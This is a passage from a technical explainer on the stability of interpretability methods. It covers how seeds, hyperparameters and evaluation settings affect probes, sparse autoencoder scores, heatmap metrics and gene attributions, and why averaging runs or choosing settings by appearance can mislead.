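| 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.98 | The step size has little visible effect, but single runs are unreliable |

In the first case, probes with the same step size differ almost as much as probes with different step sizes, so the seed explains nearly all of the difference behind the 0.78 score. In the second case, the seed hardly matters, so the low score between configurations must come from the step size. A researcher who tried only one seed per step size would see about 0.78 in the first case and 0.40 in the second, and could not tell how much of either difference the seed had caused.

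The ratio in the third column estimates how similar the two configurations' average directions are without seed noise. This requires the noise to be independent between runs and equally strong in both configurations. If its strength differs between configurations, the divisor is the square root of the product of the two within-configuration averages. The correction works for cosine similarities but not for the Jaccard index or SSIM.

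Whether a small gap such as 0.02 can be distinguished from chance depends on the number of runs. The 20 probes form 190 pairs, but each probe appears in 19 of them, so the pairs are not independent. One remedy is to shuffle the step-size labels among the 20 probes many times and count how often a random split produces a gap at least as large as the observed one. Mahale's confidence intervals likewise come from resampling configurations rather than pairs.

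Seeds should also differ between configurations. If two step sizes are both tested with seeds 1 to 10, probes with the same seed start from the same point and may agree for that reason alone.

### Measures proposed in the 2026 review

A November 2026 review of interpretability for AI safety by Barez and colleagues proposes three measures of stability. One of them, Seed-Stability, is the average similarity over all pairs of K runs with different seeds, which corresponds to the within-configuration figure above. The user chooses a similarity measure that suits the method, such as matched cosine similarities for sparse autoencoders.

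The second measure covers other settings:

HP-Sensitivity = (highest result − lowest result) / average result

One way to measure sensitivity is to divide the range of a score, such as accuracy, across the tested configurations by its mean. This is easy to compute but depends on how the user expresses the score. If a probe's accuracy ranges evenly from 95% to 97%, its sensitivity is about 0.02, but if the same results are expressed as error rates of 3% to 5%, it is 0.5. Adding configurations can widen the range but never narrow it, so methods tested on more configurations tend to look more sensitive. The measure also misses changes that don't affect the score. If two configurations produce probes with equal accuracy but perpendicular directions, the sensitivity is 0.

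Paraphrase Consistency measures whether intervening on a component, for example by removing it, has the same effect across paraphrases of a prompt. For each prompt, the score is 1 minus the ratio of the effect's variance across paraphrases to the average squared effect. Effects of 0.2 and 0.4 on two paraphrases give a score of 0.9, while effects of 0.3 and −0.3 give 0.

The review also recommends what to vary for each kind of method:

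| Method | What to vary |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Seeds |
| Circuit discovery | Hyperparameters, seeds and paraphrases |
| Probes | Seeds and the sample of training examples |
| Steering vectors | Steering strength, seeds and paraphrases |

The probe row leaves out the penalty, although the theory in the second section predicts that a converged, penalized probe depends on the penalty and not on the seed. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to separate findings that hold for every seed from those that don't, to test the main claims under other settings and paraphrases, and to report the fragile findings too. They acknowledge that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis, a caveat that also applies to the Jaccard threshold of 0.8 for circuits.

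### Stability does not prove correctness

A method that returns the same explanation for every input, seed and step size is perfectly stable but explains nothing. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) makes this point about a common measure of stability across similar inputs. The same problem affects newer measures, such as the reliability index that Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) define in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*. The index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in an explanation after small changes to the input, the model or the data. For a constant explanation, Δ is 0 and the index is 1, its maximum. Sengupta and colleagues present the index as a complement to tests of correctness.

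*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more optimistically that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones, which reflect how the model actually reasons. This is plausible when errors differ from run to run, because the runs are then unlikely to agree on the same wrong answer. It fails when all the runs share an error, as with the autoencoders whose sparsity limit was too strict. Agreement is therefore better evidence of faithfulness when the configurations differ in ways that could plausibly change the error.

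Disagreement is easier to interpret. If one configuration implies that the classifier ignores the collar and another implies that it depends on the collar, either at least one is wrong or they answer different questions. But this holds only for explanations of the same prediction. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* points out that two similar inputs may have different explanations because the classifier treats them differently.

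Barez and colleagues treat correctness separately from stability and suggest testing it by correlating a method's importance scores with the measured effects of intervening on the same components. Another option is to test the method on an artificial network or dataset built so that the right answer is known.

### Choosing settings by how sensible the result looks

People chose many of the defaults in earlier sections by looking at the results and keeping the settings that gave the clearest ones. This is circular if the results then serve as evidence about the network. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. A user who expects it to look at the boat tries ten blur radii, rejects as noisy the nine heatmaps that highlight water, and keeps the one that highlights the boat. That heatmap confirms the user's expectation only because the user selected it for doing so. If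 each heatmap independently had a 10% chance of highlighting the boat by accident, at least one of the ten would do so 65% of the time.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it confirmation bias to judge an explanation by what people think the right answer would be, without checking whether the model relied on it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that attractive visualizations can give a false sense of understanding. There is also evidence that plausibility and faithfulness are different properties of a heatmap. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* compares ways of training image classifiers to rely on the intended object. Two of them improved the plausibility of heatmaps more consistently than the fidelity score, which measures how well a heatmap captures what the classifier responds to. Another made classifiers more robust to misleading shortcuts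 but lowered the fidelity score.

Looking at results is still a reasonable way to find ideas. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* notes that an interpretability method can suggest a hypothesis for other methods to test. A user can also tune the settings on networks whose workings are known, or choose them by a criterion that doesn't involve the expected answer, such as convergence, and then fix them before looking at the case of interest.

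### The evaluation has settings too

Using a score instead of a person's judgement removes some of this circularity, but someone still has to choose the score's settings. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studies the usual way of scoring sparse autoencoder features. One language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and describes what they have in common. A second model uses the description to predict how the feature responds to texts. The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The detection score measures only whether the second model can tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.

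Researchers generated five descriptions of one feature of an autoencoder trained on Pythia-160M, each from a different random sample of ten texts that strongly activated the feature. The descriptions were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.964 between their embeddings. Their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. The researchers attribute the variation in simulation scores to the texts used for scoring, since the descriptions hardly changed.

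To see whether this was typical, they computed the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps the same score and around 0 if a feature's score in one run doesn't predict its score in the next. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, it was 0.86 when they only reworded the descriptions and −0.02 when they drew new texts. The average score over all features also shifted, from 0.52 in one draw to 0.08 in another. Independent noise in about 240 features would move the average by only about 0.02, so something must have shifted many features' scores together.

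Researchers often use these scores to compare types of autoencoder. But on Pythia-160M, the type accounted for only 2% of the variance in simulation scores, compared with 50% for the draw and 38% for the collection of texts. Feature rankings can also change even when average scores are stable. On two similar collections of web text, the average simulation scores were 0.71 and 0.67, but the ten best features overlapped less than expected by chance.

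van der Ben and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws before interpreting any difference. Their suggested minimum is an intraclass correlation of 0.5 and an overlap between top-ranked features of at least twice the chance level. The overlap requirement is lenient. If each run selects the top 10 of 250 features, two lists that share a single feature already have a Jaccard index of 0.053, about 2.6 times the chance level.

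Scores for heatmaps have the same weakness. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) examined scores that, like Deletion, are computed by removing the most important pixels first. Lower scores are better. The user must choose how many pixels to remove at a time, what to replace them with and whether to normalize the heatmap. On handwritten digits, they compared the explanation methods saliency (the plain gradient), LRP and Kernel SHAP.

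| Removed pixels become | Saliency | LRP | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 20.2 | 25.2 | 23.9 |
| A blurred version of the image | 23.0 | 19.3 | 24.9 |

Saliency ranks first when removed pixels are replaced with noise, and LRP ranks first when they are replaced with blur. Both replacements are common in published work. The researchers then searched 18 combinations of settings for the one that most favoured a given method. On a set of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first. On ImageNet, saliency stayed first whichever method they tried to favour. When they instead searched for the settings that gave a single method its best score, LRP's score on the digits fell from 25.2 to 7.9. Much of this drop may be an artefact, because removing more pixels at a time leaves fewer steps to add up, which would lower any method's score.

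There is no known right answer to tune these settings against, so Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to pick a favourable setting, but it takes much more computation, and researchers still have to choose which combinations to include.

### When the settings belong to the explained model

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* varies the settings of the models it explains. The study trained logistic regression classifiers to tell tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. It used 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 train-test splits of the patients, then ranked the genes with the attribution methods LIME and SHAP.

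Strongly and weakly penalized models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but LIME ranked different genes highest for the two groups. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 divisions for strongly penalized models and in none for weakly penalized ones. CCK was among the top 50 in 2 and 87 divisions, respectively. The average cosine similarity between explanations was 0.948 among strongly penalized models, 0.883 among weakly penalized ones and 0.830 between the two groups. Some gap was inevitable, because a clustering program had grouped the models by the similarity of their explanations. But in 98 of the 100 divisions, a penalty threshold separated the two groups exactly, which clustering doesn't guarantee.

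These gene lists describe different classifiers, unlike two heatmaps of one network, and each list may be correct for its own classifier. A better attribution method would therefore not make them agree. The disagreement doesn't matter to someone who wants to explain one particular classifier, but it is a problem for someone who reads the list as a finding about cancer, because accuracy gives little reason to prefer one classifier over another.

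### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | Unfinished runs | Time; weakens the hidden penalty of early stopping |
| A penalty that makes the optimum unique | Dependence on the start, seed and optimizer | The answer depends on the penalty's strength |
| A closed-form method | All search settings | Exists for few objectives, and often changes the objective |
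| Restarts, keeping the best objective | Runs stuck at poor optima | Several times the computation; can't choose between equally good optima |
| Averaging | Random noise around one answer | Several times the computation; blends distinct answers |
| Reporting a set of answers | Hidden disagreement | Several times the computation; harder to use |

More steps don't help a search that oscillates, and they can add noise to a synthesized image.

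A penalty works well for linear probes, but the gene study shows its limits, since every classifier there had a unique optimum. The penalty still helps because it replaces an arbitrary seed with a setting that the user can report and justify.

A closed-form method, such as the eigenvalue version of CCS, removes search error but can also hide an ambiguity that running the original method with several seeds might have revealed.

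Restarts help when one optimum is clearly better than the rest. If its basin covers 20% of the possible starting points, a single run finds it 20% of the time and the best of ten finds it 89% of the time.

Adversarial training also stabilizes heatmaps, but it does so by changing the network and not the method.

### When averaging misleads

Averaging works well when the runs scatter randomly around one answer. The second section described a probe with more weights than training examples. When its starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, two runs had a cosine similarity of about 0.76. If two users each average ten runs, the random parts largely cancel, and the cosine similarity between their averages rises to about 0.97.

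The average of two distinct solutions may not be a solution at all. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog equally well by its face or its collar. Let m₁ and m₂ be the visible fractions of the face and the collar, and suppose a mask method looks for the smallest sufficient region by maximizing

max(m₁, m₂) − 0.5(m₁ + m₂)

Showing only the face, (1, 0), scores 0.5, and so does showing only the collar, (0, 1). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), scores 0, the same as hiding both. Someone looking at the averaged heatmap would conclude that the classifier combines the two cues, although either is enough.

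The gene study showed this kind of blending on real data by simulating 50 researchers, who each averaged the explanations of 100 classifiers with different penalties and reported the top 50 genes. For 43 of them, the list covered the typical genes of both strongly and weakly penalized models more fully than any single classifier in the average. The range of penalties also mattered. After the 25 genes that both kinds of model share were excluded, the top ten genes from ranges centred on strong and on weak penalties had only 2.4 in common on average, although the classifiers' mean accuracy differed by just 0.06 percentage points.

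Keeping only the genes that recur across models has a different drawback, which is that it can miss genes specific to some models. When the simulated researchers kept genes that appeared in the top 50 of at least 70% of their models, the list shrank to 24 genes, and at least one model had all 24 in its top 50. The list contained none of the 11 genes specific to the most strongly penalized models. Pooling autoencoder features across seeds likewise discards rare features.

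A simple check for blending is the largest share of the averaged result that appears in any single run. In the simulation, the closest classifier contained 41 of the 50 reported genes. Among 20 refits of the model from a reconstructed published workflow, each on a resample of the patients, the closest contained only 23, so the averaged list described none of the models well.

If the runs fall into distinct groups, the researcher can average within each group and report each group's result, for example "seven of ten runs highlight the face and three highlight the collar". These counts measure only how many starting points lead to each result. The face does not necessarily matter more to the classifier, because a solution reached from few starting points can describe the network just as well as one reached from many.
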